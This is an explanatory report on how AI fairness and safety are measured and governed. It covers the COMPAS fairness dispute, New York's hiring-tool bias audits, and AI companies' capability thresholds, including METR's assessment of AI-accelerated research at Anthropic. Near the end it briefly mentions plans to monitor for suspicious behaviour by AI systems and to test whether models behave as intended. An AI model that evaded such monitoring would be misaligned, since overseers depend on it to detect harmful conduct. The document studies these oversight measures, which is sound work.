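Publishing the code and prompts behind a test would let many more people check the result. In the 2025 index, only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for tests of their models' abilities, and only IBM did it for tests of risk.

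## Why could fairness algorithms not settle what is fair?

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can make more mistakes about one group of people than another. Bias mitigation tries to close that gap. From about 2010, computer scientists treated this as an engineering task. They would choose a measure of unfairness, then adjust the system until it scored low enough. They found many ways to adjust systems, and IBM and Microsoft released free toolkits for doing so. Choosing the measure was harder, because reasonable measures of fairness can contradict each other.

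### What the methods equalise

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime, and wants it to treat two groups fairly. Engineers can rebalance the past records before the software learns from them, or add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the software minimises during training. They can also leave the model alone and move the threshold, the score above which the software flags somebody.

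All these methods need a target. If the target is equal selection rates, the software flags the same share of each group. If it is equal error rates, the software wrongly flags the same share of those in each group who will not reoffend, and misses the same share of those who will. If it is equal predictive value, a flag is equally reliable for both groups, so if 80% of flagged defendants in one group go on to reoffend, 80% do in the other.

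### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS software scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for everyone, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

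Both sides had their facts right. ProPublica had compared error rates and Northpointe had compared predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed both findings. She then proved that they had to occur together, using an identity that holds for any tool of this kind:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

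FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The base rate p is the share of the group who reoffend, so p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each right one. FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders the tool misses, so 1 − FNR is the share it catches.

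The table applies the identity to two invented groups. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 for both, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 700 | 280 |
| Other people flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
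| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but it is four times as likely to flag a person in group A who will not reoffend as one in group B.

An engineer could close this gap in false-positive rates only by creating another gap between the groups. Raising group B's rate to 17.5% would mean flagging 280 people who will not reoffend, and only half of that group's flags would then be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 4.4% while keeping 80% of its flags correct would mean missing 82.5% of its reoffenders instead of 30%.

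In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags had been equally reliable, this difference in reoffending rates would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which pushed the ratio closer to two.

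### What does the identity prove?

If two groups have different base rates, a tool that makes mistakes cannot have the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both. Somebody has to choose which to give up. More data and better algorithms cannot settle that choice, because the conflict arises whichever algorithm produced the scores.

The identity still leaves room for improvement. If a better tool raised the PPV in the example from 0.8 to 0.9, the false-positive rates would fall to 7.8% and 1.9%. Group A's rate would still be four times group B's, but the gap would shrink from 13 percentage points to 6, and the tool would falsely flag fewer people in both groups. The conflict is also milder when base rates are close. A blog post by davidhoze, *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, describes tests on five real datasets in which the measures became much easier to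 reconcile once researchers allowed small differences.

The identity also takes the base rates as given, but a court can count only the reoffending that is detected. If police watch one group more closely, they will record more of its crimes, and its measured base rate will be too high relative to the other group's. Statistics cannot correct for this without outside evidence about how the police behave.

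The right measure depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag adds 12 months in custody, people in the example who would not have reoffended lose an average of 2.1 months in group A and about half a month in group B, so the false-positive rate matters a great deal. But US federal courts use another score, the PCRA, to direct support to people under supervision. A flag can then be a benefit, and the people the tool misses may have the most reason to complain.

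### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of measure. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and set aside its surroundings. In this view, however, fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and employment, and applying the word to software alone is a "category error". The paper describes five traps that follow from this mistake.

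The framing trap is leaving out the people who act on a tool's output. Suppose a tool flags 30% of the defendants in each of two groups, and judges detain 90% of those flagged in the first group but 60% in the second. The tool meets the standard of equal selection rates, yet the court detains 27% of the first group and 18% of the second based on its flags.

The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool into a setting it does not suit. An employer who wrongly passes a weak CV wastes an hour on an interview, but a court that wrongly labels somebody dangerous may keep that person in jail. Software that balances these errors well for an employer may therefore balance them badly for a court. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages shared generators and paid for electricity.

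The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a hiring test deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. Failing the rule only starts the legal argument. The employer can answer that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then point to a less discriminatory test that the employer refused to use. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises popular fairness toolkits for coding the rule without these legal nuances.

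The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour in response to a new tool. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire, with questions such as how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who realise that an honest answer may count against them have a reason to lie, and their lies make the scores less accurate. A score for dangerousness can also draw judges' attention away from goals that are harder to measure, such as rehabilitation.

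The solutionism trap is to assume the answer must be a piece of technology. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release most of those charged with non-violent crimes, and would then have much less need for a risk score.

The traps are real, but they support only part of the claim. The judges in the framing example show that a fair tool cannot guarantee a fair result, but not that a tool cannot itself be unfair. Fazelpour and Lipton are more careful in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, where they write that justice and fairness have "no natural formulation within a purely predictive framework". A prediction can still do identifiable damage, which an engineer can sometimes repair.

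### A bias that engineers could reduce

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores. At that cutoff, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients from both groups, the black share of those put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

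The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably partly because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. The fault was in choosing to predict cost, and a test of predictive value based on cost would have shown little wrong, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

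The researchers trained new versions of the software to test this. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted chronic illness. The illness version was less useful to anyone mainly interested in saving money, because its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost version.

The software's manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

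One change inside the software removed most of the measured bias without any change in how doctors behaved, which counts against the strict version of Selbst and colleagues' argument. The doctors had also done little to correct the scores. They reviewed patients before enrolling them, and 19.2% of those they enrolled were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

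This case is only a partial counterexample. Spotting the fault required knowledge of how American health care treats black patients and access to data that companies rarely share. The researchers worked with the company unpaid, and the company had to agree to change its product. It had a reason to hesitate, because the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting health might have looked worse than its rivals. When the paper came out, the wider release of the improved version was still only planned.

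### What stopped people who wanted to use the tools?

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products at ten large companies, and surveyed 267 more. Many interviewees had already put a lot of effort into fairness, so the obstacles they described stop even motivated people.

Some obstacles were technical. Researchers had mostly built methods that correct a model without changing its data, but product teams preferred to fix the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to solve a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. Teams also feared side effects. One interviewee described changes that improved the fairness figures but made the product worse for particular users in ways they noticed.

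Other obstacles had little to do with algorithms. Most methods require data on each person's race or sex, which many companies do not collect or are not allowed to collect. Firms that make software for American schools, for example, usually cannot collect it because of privacy law or school policy. One team working on hiring software built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. Cryptographers had proposed ways to encrypt such data so that companies could use it only for fairness checks. Interviewees thought that much of the difficulty would be convincing policymakers and others that the encryption was secure and worth the risk of a leak.

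Incentives to work on fairness were also weak. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward fairness work, and some did it in their own time. Teams often learned of a serious problem only when customers complained or, in one engineer's words, when "someone raises hell online". The private benefit B in the adoption condition was therefore small until bad publicity added a penalty.

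Companies have since adopted more of the tools. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2022, many of the practitioners had never heard of fairness toolkits, but since 2023 many have used them routinely and adapted them to their own products. Yet more than 120 of the studies, old and new, report that companies give lower priority to responsible AI (the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns) than to building and releasing products.

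Practitioners can also misuse fairness tools. Deng and colleagues describe some who deleted sex from the data and assumed this would remove the bias, although the health software was biased without using patients' race. Others ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Conflicts between the measures make this easier, because a model that fails one can often pass another, as COMPAS did.

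Two smaller recent studies support this. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries, and reports that fairness often came second to improving accuracy, meeting deadlines and adding missing features. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people at one South American software company, where testing for bias was still largely improvised and staff complained of too little time and a lack of suitable tools. Both studies rely on volunteers' accounts of their own work, so they identify obstacles better than they show how common each one is.

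Law appears to change priorities, but it can do so without ensuring that the work gets done. Privacy ranked first in all four studies that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns, and Deng and colleagues connect this with the strength of existing privacy law. Staff also cite regulations such as the EU AI Act when they ask managers for money. But in finance, hiring and health care, where discrimination law already applied, earlier studies found firms that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

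### Do language models repeat the pattern?

Language models have brought back some of the technical difficulty. An auditor can count the scores or decisions a classifier gives people, but a chatbot writes open-ended text, where bias may appear as a stereotype or a change of tone. Holstein and colleagues found in 2018 that chatbot teams could not apply the existing measures, and Deng and colleagues report that practitioners still struggle to define a fair output or identify which groups it affects. Better measurement would be real progress on this kind of bias.

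Even a perfect measurement would leave a choice about what result to aim for. A web search team found this when it tried to fix image results for "CEO" that showed mostly white men. In user studies, many people objected that the company was manipulating the results. A company whose model writes stories about chief executives has the same problem. It can count how many of the characters are women, but it still has to decide whether to aim for half or for the share among real executives.

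The institutional obstacles have also returned, and one has grown because many firms now build on a model that another company trained. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), for instance, adapt existing models through written instructions and product design, without altering the models. A firm in this position can test for bias and reword its instructions, but it cannot rebalance the training data or retrain the model, as the maker of the health software could. It has to persuade its supplier to make those changes, and the supplier has its own costs and priorities.

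When an employer uses a language model to shortlist job applicants, however, the output is again a decision. Anyone with the records can compare how often the model selects men and women, so the older fairness measures apply, and a regulator can require employers to publish the comparison, as New York City has done for automated hiring tools.

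## What happened when New York required bias audits of hiring tools?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. The audit that Local Law 144 requires of employers is a fairly simple calculation, which specialist firms were ready to sell. A few months later, researchers looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18.

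### What employers have to do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for a job or a promotion, if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the law's requirements by giving a tool's score and an interview equal weight.

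An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants about the tool and let them request another selection process, though it does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500.

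The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

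A ratio of 0.60 would fail the four-fifths rule of thumb, which would require the tool to pass at least 40% of the women. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60, or even 0.10, and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law relies on publicity to push employers towards fairer tools. It measures fairness by selection rates and does not address competing measures.

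### Why a missing audit is not a breach

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers, which turned up two more audits.

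| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not use hiring software at all and others may give it too little weight for the law to apply. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

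Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties because one gives its score more weight. Employers also seemed unsure whether the law applied to them. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

The count has other limits. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs and could not see notices that employers sent by email. The law was only a few months old, and some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

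### Publishing a bad result can cost more than hiding it

The audits that employers did post contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8.

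An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to hide it, because the published figure could help somebody sue. In a hypothetical case, publishing a ratio of 0.60 adds five percentage points to the chance of a discrimination case costing $2 million, so publication costs the employer $100,000 on average. If the city has a 1% chance of catching an employer that hides its audit, and would impose the full $547,500 penalty, hiding costs only about $5,500 on average. The employer would gain by publishing only if the chance of being caught were above about 18%.

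An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from posting its audit. The posted audits therefore probably make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are, though the study could not show by how much.

An audit can miss discrimination even if it is done honestly and finds a good impact ratio. Employers may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the posted audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Many employers also do not record applicants' race or sex, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, so an audit may describe only the applicants who chose to report theirs.

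Combining different jobs can also hide a problem. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits but still discriminate by race and role. The invented figures below show one way this could happen.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
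| Sales | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.55 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined ratio is perfect, but the tool disadvantages group B in engineering and group A in sales. New York's rules make combining data this way more likely because they let employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data.

### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had mostly waited for complaints. It received two about hiring tools during that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

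The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if 311 had routed every call correctly, it would have brought in few complaints, because an applicant who receives no notice may not know that software was involved.

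The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Nobody has ruled on these, so some may turn out to be lawful. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that had published audits, so it could find poor audits but not employers that had posted nothing.

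Lack of expertise explains some of this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job. Lack of money is a weaker excuse for not using available help. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to give technical advice, but the department seldom asked for it when judging whether a tool or an audit met the law, and it did not use its own enforcement workbook.

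The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had barely looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking and more use of technical advice. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the audit.

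### Did enforcement improve in 2026?

The department changed direction in January 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office. His commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a new rule against hidden hotel fees and early cases about delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees. One employment agency faced a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties. None of the cases it describes concerned Local Law 144.

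The department can evidently punish firms in the job market when the violation is easy to prove, such as an illegal fee recorded on a receipt. A breach of Local Law 144 may be harder to prove because it can require knowing how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

By November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as an early priority and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But in August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to take "quiet enforcement activity" as a sign of safety. The city council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026). A bill introduced in May would create an AI office with its own complaint portal.

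### What have other governments tried?

Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, however little the AI counts toward the decision. New York only requires that such effects be measured. Illinois employers must also tell employees that they use AI, but the state has postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut will require notices but no audits from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt point out that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Employers therefore have some reason to test, since a good record could help them in court.

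Colorado passed a broader AI Act in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and employers to assess those systems every year. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments and relies mainly on notices, explanations for people who are turned down, and human review.

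The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Unlike New York's law, it places most duties on the company that supplies the software, which must manage risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A supplier can argue that its system is exempt because it does not materially influence decisions, but it must document its reasoning for regulators, and systems that profile people do not qualify. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027.

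| Place | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly audit, published by the employer | In force, with little visible enforcement |
| Illinois | No discriminatory effect, and notice to employees | In force, with detailed notice rules postponed |
| Colorado | Notice, explanation and human review | Starts January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Notice to applicants and employees | Starts October 2027 |
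| European Union | Risk management and data checks by the supplier | Starts December 2027 |

Two of the most demanding schemes, Colorado's original act and the EU's, were still untested. New York's experience shows what can go wrong with a light disclosure requirement, but no working example yet shows that a heavier one does better.

### Can applicants sue without an audit law?

American discrimination law applied to hiring software before any city required an audit. In 2023 a company whose software automatically rejected older applicants agreed to pay $365,000 to settle with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This was an actual payment, though smaller than the theoretical maximum penalty for violating Local Law 144 for a year.

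*Mobley v. Workday* could affect many more employers. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of recruitment software, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected each time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither decision found that the software discriminates.

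In October 2026, the Mobley case was still testing how far vendors can be liable for discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). If Mobley wins, vendors would have a reason to fix a tool for all their customers at once. Local Law 144 doesn't give them that reason because it places duties on employers and employment agencies, most of which rent their software and cannot retrain it.

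A lawsuit can also overcome null compliance, because a court can order a company to hand over its records, including how a tool scored people and what recruiters did with the scores, whatever the company believes about Local Law 144. But suits are slow and expensive, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to start one. Mills also describes a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcement against disparate impact, meaning unequal results whether or not anyone intended them, contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. If federal agencies act on that view, more of the enforcement will fall to states and private plaintiffs.

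### Which failures came from the law itself?

Even perfect enforcement would not have fixed the faults in the law's drafting. Employers could still avoid the law by giving a tool's score slightly less weight, and they could still use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.10 once they had published the figure. Applicants would still have no general right to a human review. PYMNTS reports that the original proposal aimed to cover most automated hiring tools, so the narrow scope was chosen later.

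The misrouted calls, the unused technical advice and the violations missed at 32 companies were enforcement failures that the department could have avoided without a change in the law.

It is less clear whether the law or the department was responsible for the lack of proactive enforcement. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that it did, and that the department rarely used that power. The Comptroller seems right at least about public material, since the department reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints. It is harder to find out how an employer weighs a score inside its own hiring process. The law's narrow definition makes weak enforcement worse here, because an inspector has to establish how recruiters made their decisions before asking whether an audit is missing.

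Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then often tell from the software alone that the law applied. They also propose a common public repository for audits, which would make missing ones much easier to spot. Each student spent up to half an hour on each of four employers, so their search could have taken as much as 310 hours in total. Neither change would make employers stop using a biased tool, so the researchers also raise the possibility of a minimum impact ratio. They concede that any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt. An employer could also meet it on pooled data while the tool still disadvantaged applicants for particular jobs.

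## Are evaluations of dangerous capabilities following the same course?

AI companies write safety frameworks for their most capable models. Unlike New York's bias audits, these frameworks include a pass mark. A company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says in advance what it will do if the model proves too capable. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reached thresholds they had set for themselves.

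### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a given level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

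| Step | What the company does | Measurement or decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | Chooses which abilities are too dangerous without extra protection | Decision |
| Test the model | Records how well it performs relevant tasks | Measurement |
| Compare the two | Judges whether the results mean the model has crossed the threshold | Both |
| Add safeguards | Builds protections, tests them and judges whether they are good enough | Both |
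| Release, delay or stop | Weighs the remaining risk against the cost of waiting | Decision |

The plan worked fairly well while the safeguards were manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, which includes classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. The company says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. A pause would put it at a much greater disadvantage, because rivals could use the time to overtake it.

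### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision partly because risk is hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

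Anthropic's other reasons were institutional. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard for protecting models from the most capable state hackers, and judged that meeting it was "currently not possible".

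The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces nonbinding public goals, some of which have produced results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early, though this is the company's own assessment.

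Anthropic argues against pausing unilaterally because, if careful developers stopped and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. This is the first-mover penalty with an added harm to the public, since a careful company that falls behind also loses influence over how others build AI. The argument is sound if the rivals would carry on and are less careful, but any company could mistakenly believe this of its rivals.

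In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic, in revising its policy, had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also asked how much the company had benefited from people who relied on those commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

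Karnofsky's point weakens the charge of a broken promise but strengthens the case that the promise was never adequate. A commitment to pause matters most when rivals refuse to, because a company that pauses then loses ground to them. If the company can withdraw the commitment because rivals won't pause, the commitment offers little protection against competitive pressure.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

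One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A single model could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" its models to improve as much in one year as they would have in two without much help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, because extra staff or computing power could also raise the pace.

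METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, studied the second possibility with access to Anthropic's internal data. Using a score that combines many benchmarks, it found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that allowing for error in each model's score gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8, while different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team judged the true pace to be about double the earlier one, partly from other evidence, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, which fall on either side of the threshold of 2.

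Staff opinions are even harder to interpret. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The estimate is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

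Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI assistance does not supply it. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the improvement in methods, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten because new ideas get harder to find. METR still treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people are poor judges of their own speed.

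Anthropic had already relied on staff opinion in its February risk report, where it argued that its models posed little risk of automating research. The models had done too well on most of the relevant tests for the scores to reveal much, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also objected that research could speed up substantially before AI automated it fully. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

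Better measurement would clearly help here, unlike in the case of the Sora clip whose credentials platforms discarded. But it might not determine what a company does. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that it has crossed a threshold. It would lose 3 units by delaying its next model. If it has crossed the threshold and doesn't delay, the expected harm is 20 units, of which the company would bear 2.

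| Chance that it has crossed | Company's expected loss from carrying on | Everyone's expected loss from carrying on | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 8 | 3 |
| 100% | 2 | 20 | 3 |

If the company counts everybody's losses, it should delay in both cases, but if it counts only its own, it should carry on in both, even when a perfect test has removed all doubt.

### The dispute over the August risk report

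In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

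METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators still agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

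### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks in filings for investors. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a system card saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it wrote that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements can both be true, because the system card covered only one model, while the later statement was about the direction of the research.

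Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its work.

According to Zinner, the policy's plans for this threshold include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats or suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The plans also include ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

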